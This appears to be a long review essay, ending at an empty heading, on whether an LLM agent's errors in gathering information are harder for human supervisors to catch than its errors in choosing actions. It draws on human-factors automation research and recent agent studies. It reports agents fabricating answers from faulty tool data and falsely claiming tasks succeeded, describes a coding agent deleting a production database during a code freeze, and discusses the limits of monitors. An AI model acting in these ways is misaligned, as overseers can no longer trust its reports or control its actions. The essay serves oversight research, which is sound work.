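# Does automating earlier information-processing stages make AI agent failures harder to oversee?

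## The four stages of automation and the task of overseeing an AI agent

Human-factors research studies how people work with machines. Since the 1970s, one of its main subjects has been how automating part of a job affects the pilots, plant operators and air traffic controllers who do it. The same question now applies to office workers who use agents built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM agent can search a company's files, draw a conclusion from them and act on it, while a human supervisor remains responsible for noticing and correcting its failures. The agent may fail because it gathered the wrong information, or because it gathered the right information and then chose badly. Researchers have not settled which kind of failure is harder for the supervisor to notice and correct. The terms they use to study this question come from aviation and process control.

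### Stages and levels

The first scales treated automation as a single quantity. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank defined ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, begins its history of autonomy scales with these levels. Near the bottom, the computer offers a person a selection of options. Further up, it picks an option and carries it out unless the person vetoes it, and at the top it acts without human involvement.

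*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages according to the kind of work the machine takes over. Information acquisition is finding, selecting and reading source data, such as files, messages, pages or instrument readings. Information analysis combines that data into an assessment, such as a summary or a diagnosis. Action selection is choosing or recommending what to do, and action implementation is doing it. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level at one stage does not determine the level at another. For example, a hospital system may diagnose a patient with no human help and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor.

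Parasuraman and colleagues meant the four stages as a practical guide for designers. They argued that automation takes over some of people's work but also changes what they do, and can give them new coordination tasks. They therefore wanted designers to judge a proposed level of automation at a given stage first by its effect on human performance, and then by factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

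Suppose a company has a yearly licence for design software. The finance manager gives the renewal to an agent, whose only rule is to renew unless the price rises by more than 10 per cent. Handling the renewal means finding the contract, summarising its terms, deciding whether to renew or cancel, and sending the notice to the vendor. The manager can delegate more or less of each step.

| Stage | Low level of automation | High level of automation |
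|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The agent lists every file that mentions the vendor, and the manager opens them | The agent picks a file and reads it, and the manager sees none |
| Information analysis | The agent copies out the clauses on price and notice | The agent reports one conclusion, such as "the price rises 3 per cent" |
| Action selection | The agent sets out the case for renewing and for cancelling | The agent settles on one of them |
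| Action implementation | The agent drafts the notice, and the manager sends it | The agent sends the notice |

A manager who wants to make the final decisions about money but has no time for filing might choose the high level of automation in the first two rows and the low level in the last two. A single scale can't represent that arrangement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user: an operator directs every action, a collaborator and a consultant do progressively less, an approver gives the go-ahead only in specified risky situations, and an observer only watches. Someone who approves the cancellation of a licence is an approver on that scale whether or not they have seen the contract.

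### How an LLM agent works

The programmer Simon Willison defines an LLM agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any program the model can call, such as a file search, a database query or an email client. The model only produces text. At each step, it receives the goal, a list of the tools and the record of the run so far, and writes a request for a tool. The surrounding software, known as the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops and outputs a request for help.

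Anthropic's policy paper *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates the loop with an agent that files expense receipts in a company's system. The system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap, so it asks permission to fetch the expense policy, reads it, and continues with a revised plan. An agent can thus return to information acquisition mid-job, and a long run may pass through the stages many times.

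In the licence task, the calls that search the shared drive and open a file are information acquisition. The model's summary is information analysis, its decision to renew or cancel is action selection, and its call to the email tool is action implementation. Choosing a search query is also a decision, but it belongs with acquisition because it concerns where to look. The process is fluid and may not fit neatly into four stages. However we divide it, the model's only information about this particular contract is the text its tool calls returned, so the summary, the decision and the notice all depend on that text.

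The supervisor sees a trace, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls, results and explanations. They may also get a chance to step in, and commercial products already handle this differently depending on the stage. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, file reads and searches need no approval, while shell commands and file edits do. In Anthropic's other products, users can let an agent read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes similar checkpoints in other companies' products. Amazon's agent platform can ask the user to confirm a proposed action or hand control back so that the user can change the action's details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject individual tool calls.

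Some designs do not let the model trigger external actions. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, a 2026 study of templates on the automation platform n8n, distinguishes workflows where the model only drafts, summarises or transforms text from those where its output triggers an external action, either directly or after a logical test.

Most of these checkpoints guard against damage, which is sensible since reading a file doesn't change it. As a result, a person typically reviews the agent's work at the point of action, after the agent has finished reading. The labels on some tools also focus on damage. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, and the default is that a tool may be destructive. These labels are only hints, and none of them indicates whether the information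 a tool returns is current or complete.

### One cancelled licence, two errors

The company's shared drive holds two contracts with the software vendor. The 2023 contract sets a 20 per cent increase at renewal. The 2025 contract, which replaced it, caps the increase at 3 per cent. Under the manager's rule, the agent should renew.

In one run, the search ranks the 2023 file first, and the agent reads only that file. It reports a 20 per cent increase in its summary and cancels, as the rule requires. This is an acquisition error, and every later step is correct given the file the agent read. In another run, the agent reads the 2025 contract, reports a 3 per cent increase, and cancels anyway. This is an action-selection error, because the agent had adequate information but made the wrong choice.

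The vendor receives the same notice in both cases, but the manager sees different evidence. After the action-selection error, a careful reader can spot the mistake from the trace alone, because a 3 per cent rise does not justify cancellation under a 10 per cent limit. After the acquisition error, the trace is consistent throughout, and the evidence of the mistake is in a file that the agent never opened.

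The contrast is this clear only because the rule is explicit. If the manager had told the agent to renew as long as the software was still worth the money, a bad cancellation might not contradict anything in the trace, and the manager could catch it only by judging the software's worth themselves. A manager who knows the contract can also catch the acquisition error, since anyone who negotiated the 3 per cent cap would question the figure of 20.

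### What a supervisor has to do

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Sheridan described the supervision of machines such as autopilots as a cycle of planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced software developers work with coding agents and found that the cycle needed changing, because developers also waited for the agent, reviewed its finished work, fixed things by hand, and updated the instructions and other materials they reuse across tasks. A supervisor may therefore catch an error before, during or well after the run.

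Each of those moments is better for catching some errors than others. Claude Code has a Plan Mode, in which the agent shows its whole plan and the user edits or approves it before the agent carries it out. Anthropic introduced it because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. In the licence task, though, a plan written before the agent has opened any file would be the same in the good run and in both bad ones: find the contract, summarise it, apply the rule, send the notice.

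"Harder to oversee" can mean several things, and it helps to put four questions to any error.

- Does the supervisor notice it? The manager may see at once that cancelling is odd, or may approve the notice along with a dozen others.
- Does the supervisor find its cause? A manager who sees the wrong cancellation and blames the rule will rewrite the rule, and next year the agent will open the 2023 contract again.
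- Can the supervisor correct it in time? Before the notice goes out, a click is enough. Afterwards the vendor may hold the company to it.
- How much harm follows if nobody corrects it? One cancelled licence costs the same whatever led to it, but an agent that keeps reading the old contract may also get the budget forecast wrong.

An error can be easy to notice but hard to undo, since many mistakes become obvious only when it is too late to reverse them.

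Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons why people who oversee agents may fail at the first question. The overseer is usually also the user, who has to monitor the agent while trying to finish a job. Traces are long and dense, and agents produce them faster than anyone can read them. Repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop attending to what they approve. Agents also misreport what their tools returned, so a supervisor who reads only the explanations may rely on claims that the tool results don't support. This is a position paper that bases its argument on other people's findings and contains no new measurements. Its account of passive approval is also incomplete, since Anthropic usage data cited in the *Singapore Consensus* suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than newcomers but also interrupt their agents more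 often.

### Breakdowns and silent errors

Unlike a breakdown, which stops the work or raises an alarm, a silent error produces output that looks normal. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) distinguishes agents' broken tool calls, which usually return an error message, time out or send back garbled data, from calls that return a well-formed response, marked as successful, with a wrong number in it.

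How an agent behaves depends heavily on the kind of tool fault it meets. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents multi-step tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced tool faults in 2,100 runs. When a tool returned incomplete data that looked plausible, 38.3 per cent of runs ended in fabrication, a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. One agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the true figure was 48,750, because the tool had returned only half the rows. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3 per cent of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1 per cent in what the paper classes as honest failure, where the agent reported the problem or gave no result. The paper calls the underlying mechanism silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds on it.

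Both of those faults occurred during information acquisition, so a failure at this stage can be loud or silent. In the licence task, a locked folder is a breakdown that the manager will probably hear about. The superseded contract is a silent error and, unlike a truncated file, involves no tool malfunction. Kaynar and colleagues reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent of runs with a monitoring program that, among other checks, looks for the answer's main figures in the tools' output. That check would pass the 20 per cent increase, because the figure appears in the 2023 contract. Their experiment had no human supervisors, so it measures what would reach a supervisor but not how the supervisor would respond.

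Later stages can have silent errors too. An agent may report that it has sent the notice when the notice is still in a drafts folder. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined such false reports of success on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps whose outcomes can be checked against a database. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, these false reports made up 75.8 per cent of all failures. Comparing a silent acquisition error with an obvious failure at a later stage would therefore prove little about the stages.

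### How people go wrong with automation

Oversight fails when a machine makes an error and the person overseeing it fails to catch the error. People may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output without checking it against other evidence. They make omission errors when they miss a problem because the automation didn't report it, as when the manager lets the cancellation deadline pass because the agent failed to warn of it. They make commission errors when they follow wrong output despite evidence that contradicts it, as when the manager approves the cancellation based on the 2023 contract although the 2025 contract is in the same shared drive.

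The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both for NASA. In the first study reported in *Automation* (Skitka, 1998), 80 students worked at a simulated cockpit task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the aid could err and that the gauges were always right. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent when it was 94. Across all 100 events, students with the aid still did better than those without, with about 89 correct responses against 84.

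Two features of that task limit what we can learn from it about agents. The gauges were on the same screen as the aid, whereas the manager has to look for the 2025 contract. The aid's messages also combined two stages, announcing an event and prescribing the response, so a student who obeyed a false message may have been misled by either the information or the recommendation.

Automation bias presupposes that the person could have checked the output. To check it, they need situation awareness, which is a grasp of the current state of the task and where it is heading. A manager with good situation awareness remembers that the company signed a new contract in 2025 and knows roughly when notice is due. A manager whose agent has handled every contract for two years may know neither, and may approve the cancellation even after reading the trace carefully.

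### The question and two answers to it

An LLM agent's errors in gathering information may be worse for a supervisor than its errors in choosing an action, because they spread into everything built on them, can leave a consistent trace, and lie in source data that the supervisor no longer reads. The opposing view is that automating action selection does more harm. It draws on a classic laboratory finding, the lumberjack effect, in which a higher degree of automation helps while the machine works but hurts when it fails, most of all once the machine moves from analysing to choosing. On this view, a person who still has to decide keeps thinking about the task and so has some chance of noticing bad information. The two views rest partly on different comparisons, since the laboratory finding concerns how much of the job the machine takes over, while the worry about acquisition concerns where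 an error enters when the machine does nearly all of it. An agent that handles the licence from search to notice has already taken over action selection, whether or not it reads the right contract.

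## Theoretical arguments about which errors are harder to catch

The arguments for both answers rely little on experiments. The argument that acquisition errors are worse starts from what evidence a supervisor sees, while the one against automating action selection starts from what happens to people when they stop making choices themselves.

### The chain from world to action

An agent's work forms a chain from the world to a record, then an assessment, then an action. The record is the text that the agent's tools returned, which is only part of the trace. In the licence task, the world includes the contract now in force, the record is the old contract, the assessment is a 20 per cent rise and the action is the cancellation. Each link depends on the world only through the link before it.

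A supervisor who sees both the record and the action can catch a mistaken cancellation after a 3 per cent rise by comparing the two. To check the record itself, the supervisor needs another source of information. The agent's assessment and action can't serve as that source because the agent derived both from the record, so they would be just as consistent with it if it were wrong.

Bayes' rule makes this more exact:

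odds after reading = odds before reading × P(trace if the record is wrong) / P(trace if the record is right)

The likelihood ratio is how often a given kind of trace appears with wrong records, divided by how often it appears with right ones. Suppose 5 per cent of records are wrong, so the odds that a record is wrong are 1 to 19 before the supervisor reads the trace. If that kind of trace appears equally often with wrong and right records, the ratio is 1, and even the most careful reading leaves the odds at 1 to 19.

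The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, extends the point to anything the agent does afterwards. For a chain from world W to record R to assessment S to action A, I(W;A) ≤ I(W;S) ≤ I(W;R), where I(X;Y) is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A long summary or ten pages of reasoning can't contain more information about the contract in force than the file did, and may well contain less. If the old contract has its date on the first page and the agent's summary omits it, a supervisor who reads only the summary doesn't see the best clue to the error.

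*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) proves a related result about automated monitors. Suppose two runs leave the same internal record, meaning every input, state, output and log the system can read, but only one of the runs has kept to its goal. A monitor that reads only this record must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Li, Liu and colleagues give the example of a bibliography entry, which can look the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so only a search of the literature settles it. They cite an audit that found references to nonexistent works in roughly one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026. They also mention a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The error came to light only after a university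 researcher alerted the media.

This result rules out a monitor that is right on every run, but not one that is right on most runs. It also doesn't show which stage's errors are harder to catch, because it applies to any question whose answer lies outside the record. The standard for a good decision can lie outside the record too, as when an agent is told to renew whatever is still worth the money. The chain argument therefore singles out acquisition errors only where the goal is explicit enough to check an action against.

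The likelihood ratio is also rarely exactly 1. The search that ranked the 2023 file first may have listed the 2025 file below it, which gives a supervisor who reads the list a reason to doubt the record. An LLM also has knowledge from its training, so the agent's assessment may not depend only on the record, and it may remark that a 20 per cent rise is unusual. The theorem doesn't limit what a manager already knows, and it doesn't account for effort. A summary can't add information to a forty-page contract, but it can point a busy manager to a clause they would have missed.

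### An example with invented numbers

How much the argument matters depends on how often supervisors open the source data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent does 1,000 runs. In 50 of them the record is wrong (an acquisition error) and every later step is sound. In another 50 the record is right but the agent chooses the wrong action (an action-selection error). The supervisor opens the source data in 20 per cent of runs and catches 90 per cent of the acquisition errors in those runs. They compare the action with the record in every run and catch 60 per cent of the action-selection errors.

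| | Acquisition errors | Action-selection errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 runs | 50 | 50 |
| How often the supervisor makes the check that could expose them | 20% | 100% |
| Share they catch when they make it | 90% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 9 | 30 |
| Errors missed | 41 | 20 |

When this supervisor looks, they are better at spotting a bad record than a bad choice, but they still miss twice as many bad records as bad choices overall. They leave the sources closed in 800 runs, and 40 of those records are wrong. This is 5 per cent, the same error rate as before anyone read a trace.

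If the supervisor opens the sources in more than two-thirds of runs, acquisition errors become easier to catch than bad choices. If the screen always showed the sources and the supervisor always read them, they would catch 45 acquisition errors and 30 bad choices. That result holds only if the screen shows everything the agent should have read. Showing the 2023 contract next to the agent's summary exposes a misread clause but doesn't reveal that a newer contract exists. If half of the 50 acquisition errors were misreadings and half were wrong or missing files, reading every displayed source would catch only 22 or 23 of them, and acquisition errors would again be harder to catch.

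Implausible records help the supervisor catch errors with less extra checking. Suppose half of the wrong records look odd to the supervisor, and so do 5 per cent of the right ones. An odd-looking record then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the chance that it is wrong from 5 per cent to about 34. A supervisor who opens the sources for every odd record and for 20 per cent of the rest would catch 27 acquisition errors instead of 9, and would open the sources in only about 58 more runs. This works only if wrong records tend to look odd, and a superseded contract from the right vendor may look ordinary because it is a genuine contract.

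If nobody can undo the action, the timing of the review matters more than the catch rate. A supervisor who reviews runs after the agent has acted is too late to stop any of the errors and can only prevent repeats. Acquisition errors leave less evidence than bad choices, but a supervisor who reviews runs before the agent acts has more time to find them, because they occur when the agent reads the wrong file and a bad choice occurs later, when the agent decides what to do.

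Li and colleagues recommend a check before any serious irreversible action, and cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database during a code freeze. They also work out how far apart checks on a long task may be. If each unit of work is right with probability p, given that all the earlier ones were, then the probability that L units in a row are all right is at least p^L. At p = 0.95, this lower bound stays above one half for at most 13 units. Yet in the same model, a single check at the end of a 100-unit task leaves at most about 1 per cent of tasks wrong, provided that it repairs 99 per cent of whatever it finds, which would require access to the sources. The case for checking earlier therefore rests mostly on damage that a final check would come too late to repair.

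### What people lose when they stop choosing

The opposing argument comes from research on memory. People remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. Christopher Wickens, one of the psychologists behind the four-stage model, applies this effect to automation. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) says that "if you don't act, you can't remember".

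A manager deciding whether to renew a software licence must find out the new price, recall the rule and perhaps ask who still uses the software. The manager can then use this knowledge if something goes wrong. If an agent makes the decision, the manager can skip these steps. Wickens describes three problems that can follow when automation fails. People may not notice the failure, because they have stopped monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. If they do notice, they may not understand what is wrong, because they took no part in what happened. After long enough, they may also have lost the skill to do the job by hand.

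This argument implies that a person who has given up choosing is worse at catching both wrong records and wrong choices, not that wrong choices are harder to catch. In an experiment that Wickens describes in the talk, operators of a simulated robotic arm steered a load by hand, steered it by hand with an on-screen line marking the path, or let an autopilot follow the line. After six trials without a fault, all three groups got wrong coordinates on the seventh. The failure did the most damage with the autopilot, even though the fault was bad information in every condition, so the error did not arise in the stage the autopilot had taken over. Together, the two arguments suggest that the worst case for a supervisor is a wrong record used by an agent that also chooses and acts.

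Handing the choice back to people means losing some of the benefit of automation when it works. Wickens would rather keep the automation and show people the raw data it is processing. In an air traffic study described in the same talk, controllers who had an extra display of aircraft altitudes coped much better with an aid's first bad recommendation. But the altitudes on that display were correct, and Wickens acknowledges that the study did not include a failure of the automation that supplies the information. It is therefore little help in predicting what happens when the data themselves are misleading.

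People may also start to disengage before they make the choice. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, writing on AI-assisted decisions, argue that a system which replaces a person's analysis can turn the decision-maker into a passive supervisor who reflects less and scrutinises less critically. Suppose a manager reads in a finished summary that the price will rise 20 per cent, and a clear rule sets the limit at 10. The manager still formally makes the decision, but has hardly anything left to think about, and the generation effect can only protect someone who still has some thinking to do.

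The other part of the case is that a wrong action takes effect at once, whereas a wrong summary does no harm until somebody acts on it. When an agent only gathers and summarises information, a person has a chance to catch each error before it does harm. Automating the choice of action removes that check for errors from every stage, including the earliest.

Bad choices may also be harder to recognise than the example assumed. A diagnosis eventually turns out to be right or wrong, but the choice of treatment depends on how one weighs an unnecessary operation against an untreated illness. A machine may weigh them differently from the patient without getting any fact wrong. With the other invented numbers unchanged, action-selection errors become the harder kind to catch if the supervisor's comparison catches fewer than 18 per cent of them. That seems unlikely for a renewal rule with a number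 in it, but not for a task such as "hire the best candidate".

### When the agent chooses the evidence

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that a person kept at the point of decision may contribute almost nothing, even though keeping one there is the obvious remedy if one accepts the generation-effect argument. The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. One step, data fusion, combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and human reports into a single picture. Davidovic expects armed forces to give more of this work to LLM agents, though it is unclear how far they have gone. For instance, there is no public evidence that Anduril's battle-management platform Lattice has such an agent at its core.

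Davidovic argues that the four features that make these agents attractive for the work also move judgement away from people. The agents take initiative, for example by sending a sensor for a second look without asking anyone. They interpret unstructured material. They break a commander's order into sub-goals and reorder them as conditions change. They also remember past events, so a radar pattern that once came before an ambush can raise today's threat rating for a quiet sector.

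In one of Davidovic's examples, radar reports a vehicle moving at 45 miles an hour and a camera tracker reports one moving at 38. An agent could infer that both instruments detected the same vehicle, with different delays and from different angles, and report one contact. A commander would often want this. But if the inference is wrong, there are two vehicles and the commander sees only one, without the disagreement between the instruments that might have raised a doubt. The data-processing inequality describes this kind of loss in general terms.

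Davidovic argues that human control at least requires human judgement to be a key part of explaining and justifying an outcome, such as why the military struck one target and not another. That choice depends mainly on the intentions behind the mission and the data that identify the target. If an agent interprets both, a human's final order no longer explains much about the choice of target.

Critics can answer that people exercised their judgement earlier, when they built and tested the agent. Judgement before deployment already counts as a form of control in arms-control talks. Davidovic replies that the agent's changing sub-goals and memory put too much distance between the developers' intentions and any particular strike. Davidovic takes more seriously the objection that people could monitor the agent while it works, because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who call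 for human judgement. But nobody could follow so many decisions without another AI tool, which would have to do some interpreting of its own. Davidovic leaves open whether it is enough for people to oversee that tool.

Davidovic uses an example to answer the natural objection that the human still makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near the scene and that the accused owns the right type of gun, but leaves out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. We would explain the mistake almost entirely by what the officer left out, rather than by the prosecutor signing the papers.

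The prosecutor is in the same position as a supervisor facing an acquisition error, reasoning soundly from a record with no visible gap. But what explains a mistake is a separate question from who could have prevented it. A prosecutor can ask for the rest of the file, and a defence lawyer has every reason to produce the alibi. Courts deal with selective evidence by giving other people access to the sources, and a company can do the same for whoever supervises its agents. Commanders also relied on evidence selected by staff officers long before agents existed. Davidovic could reply that humans exercised judgement throughout that process. That matters for who is responsible, but it doesn't show that commanders caught more errors, and the paper has no measurements of how many errors they catch. Davidovic's argument about the value of a final sign-off is harder to answer, because a person who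 can't get at the evidence the agent left out isn't checking it, however senior they are.

### Whether agents have separate stages

The arguments so far assume that one can tell at which stage an error entered, which is often doubtful with LLM agents. The chain runs once from world to action, but an agent repeats the stages many times, and its assessment at one step determines what it reads at the next. An agent that has concluded from the 2023 contract that the price will rise 20 per cent may then look for the cancellation clause and never look for a newer contract. Its failure to open the 2025 file is an acquisition error, but a premature conclusion caused it. Davidovic's agents work in the same way when they decide which sensor to use next.

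A single model also usually handles every stage. In an older control system, engineers might build the sensor and the decision rule separately, so there was less reason to expect both to fail together. An agent's model writes the query, reads the result and makes the choice, so one misunderstanding can affect all three. If it takes "renewal" to mean buying a new licence, it may open the price list instead of the contract and then choose based on list prices. The invented example oversimplified by putting the two kinds of error in separate runs.

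Correlated errors can make a supervisor's job easier or harder. Comparing a bad record with a bad choice may expose both if they conflict, but errors that come from the same misunderstanding will tend to agree, so the comparison will catch fewer of them. A second pass by the same model is a weak remedy for the same reason. Early mistakes can also make later ones more likely within a run. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened to models that answered without extended reasoning, while the accuracy of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn.

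Errors can also repeat across runs, which helps the supervisor. Suppose all 50 acquisition errors in the example came from one outdated file. The supervisor has only an 18 per cent chance of catching each error, but an 86 per cent chance of catching at least one of the first ten. Catching one is enough to stop the rest if the supervisor traces it to the file and deletes the file. The chain argument applies to a single run, so an organisation that properly audits a sample of runs can do much better than the argument implies, at least against recurring faults.

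The stages are still useful for labeling particular events. For example, a log can show whether the agent opened the right file before it made a choice. The stages are less useful for describing how an agent is built, and critics of the stage model had made a similar complaint about older machines.

### The dispute over levels and stages

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that levels of autonomy are an insufficient basis for designing teams of people and machines, because they don't account well enough for how the members depend on one another. In the licence task, a table of who does which stage doesn't show that the manager can judge the agent's summary only if the agent passes on the clause it is based on, or that the agent can find the right contract only if somebody has archived the old one.

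David Kaber, an engineer who had helped to write one of the standard scales of automation, also criticised the approach. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports Kaber's complaint that individual experiments gave inconsistent results, and that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Such models are of little use to a designer if they don't match what people do. Kaber wanted to repair the framework, and *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) calls for more detailed versions that describe how people respond to each level in normal and abnormal conditions. These slides also summarise other specialists' objections, including Neelam Naikar's that levels describe who does what at present, but miss who could do it and how that changes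 over time. Naikar's objection clearly applies to an agent that alternates between reading and deciding.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will fix a framework that has predicted poorly for decades. They cite a report for the US aviation regulator in which several airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features in ways that don't fit a single scale. At a workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote both the original ten levels and the four-stage model, also had doubts. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as writing that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable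 objective".

The airlines' experience is stronger evidence against a single scale of automation levels than against dividing automation into stages, because stages let a designer choose the level for each function separately. Jamieson and Skraaning consider this approach and warn that it could lead to a separate description for every situation and no general predictions.

Replying to Kaber, *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can address some of the concerns. The NASA talk makes one such simplification by reducing the four stages to two, situation assessment ("what's going on") and decision ("what do we do?"). This suits LLM agents in one way, because their reading and analysing overlap with each other more than either does with sending a notice. But it merges acquisition and analysis,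 so a file the agent never opened and a file it misread count as the same failure, even though the supervisor can find the misreading in the trace and can't find the missing file there. Two stages may be enough to predict how engaged a person stays, which was Wickens's concern, but they are too few to predict what evidence that person has.

### When the older findings should transfer

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defend the lumberjack model, argue in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a proper test requires the support system itself to fail, for instance by suggesting a wrong step or not reporting a critical state. A fault in the plant that the system helps people manage does not count, and more automation may well help with it. An agent that reads a superseded contract therefore meets the condition, while a vendor that breaks a contract the agent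 read correctly does not. They also accept that it remains an open question how well the lumberjack effect applies to real, complex workplaces.

The older comparisons are also most useful when a person could realistically do more of the work. They compare people who choose for themselves with people whose machine chooses for them, so they are relevant to a company deciding whether its agent should stop at a summary or also cancel licences. They are much less useful to a company whose agent already does everything and that wants to know whether to worry more about how the agent reads information or how it chooses actions.

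What the person has to do after the automation fails also matters. Many older studies measured return-to-manual performance, which is how well a person does the task after the machine stops. Those results should apply when the agent is down and the manager has to handle renewals alone. They are weaker evidence about silent errors, where the manager doesn't know there is anything to take over. Studies in which the automation kept running but gave wrong output are closer to that case.

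Another difference is that operators of the robotic arm had camera views of the workspace, so they had some chance of seeing that the guidance was leading them into a table. The manager with the wrong contract would have to look for the right one to notice the error. Laboratory results may therefore understate how hard acquisition errors are to catch in an agent's work. A company could make these errors easier to catch by showing the supervisor what the agent found but did not open.

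According to Wickens, automation does the most harm when it first fails after a long stretch without faults, because people have come to trust it. An agent that makes a visible mistake every few days, however, doesn't build that trust, and its supervisor gets regular practice at catching errors. As agents improve and their mistakes become rare, their supervisors will be in a position more like that of the laboratory operators.

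The findings should also transfer better to simple designs than to agents that choose their own steps. A program that retrieves three documents, summarises them and waits for a person to decide has recognisable stages, so a researcher could put a fault into one stage and hold the others constant. When an agent chooses its own searches, a fault in the first document changes which documents it opens next, so the researcher can control where the error starts but not how many stages it affects before the supervisor looks.

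## Laboratory experiments on wrong information and wrong recommendations

The decision aids that psychologists tested from the 1990s onwards were much simpler than an agent that chooses its own searches. A researcher could write a faulty message in advance, decide when it would appear and show it to everyone using the aid. Typically, some people worked without an aid, some had an aid that described the situation (called status or information support), and some had an aid that recommended a response. Each aid was right most of the time. Researchers measured how much a wrong message harmed performance by comparing people who received it with people who faced the same problem without an aid.

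In most of these experiments, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong descriptions. This finding may not apply to agents that only gather and summarise information, because the descriptions tested were nearly always finished diagnoses, and people could nearly always see the evidence behind them immediately or with one click.

### Describing a problem or prescribing a response

In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. One aid displayed an aircraft's identity, and another recommended whether to engage. Both helped when they were right, but a wrong recommendation hurt performance more than a wrong identity.

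Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, found the same pattern among pilots dealing with icing. Ice on the wings or the tailplane can make an aircraft stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so confusing the two can make matters worse. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. The displays were right 70 per cent of the time.

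Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in a paper on the wider icing project, explain that the simulator moved and reproduced the shaking that real ice causes in the airframe and controls. Every pilot could therefore feel some evidence about the ice, whatever the display showed. Pilots stalled 30 per cent of the time without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. Bragg and colleagues don't break these figures down by display, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

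At those rates, pilots using an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time would stall in about 39 per cent of cases (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time for pilots to stall no more often than they do without it. The real threshold could be higher, because pilots might check a more reliable aid less and stall more often when it is wrong.

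Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues made an exception for emergencies, when a pilot may be better off with an immediate command even if it might be wrong. A manager renewing a licence has more time than a pilot whose plane is about to stall, so on this reasoning the agent should report the price without recommending whether to renew.

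Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) made the comparison in a simulated battlefield task, where 18 people matched friendly units to enemy targets. An information aid listed the distances between units. Three decision aids ranked the possible pairings, and the most automated showed only the best one. When the aids were right 80 per cent of the time, wrong output from the decision aids reduced accuracy more than wrong output from the information aid. When they were right only 60 per cent of the time, wrong output of either kind reduced accuracy. The advantage of the information aid therefore depended on its reliability.

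In an earlier experiment with a battlefield task, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, whether people worked for ten minutes or thirty. They also slowed people down more, but only in the thirty-minute sessions. Even thirty minutes is much shorter than the time an office worker might spend supervising an agent.

A likely reason for the pattern is that a description leaves the pilot some thinking to do. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to remember how to recover from tail ice, and while doing so may notice that the controls don't feel right. This extra step is small, though, because each type of ice has its own standard recovery.

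### The same wrong diagnosis with three different aids

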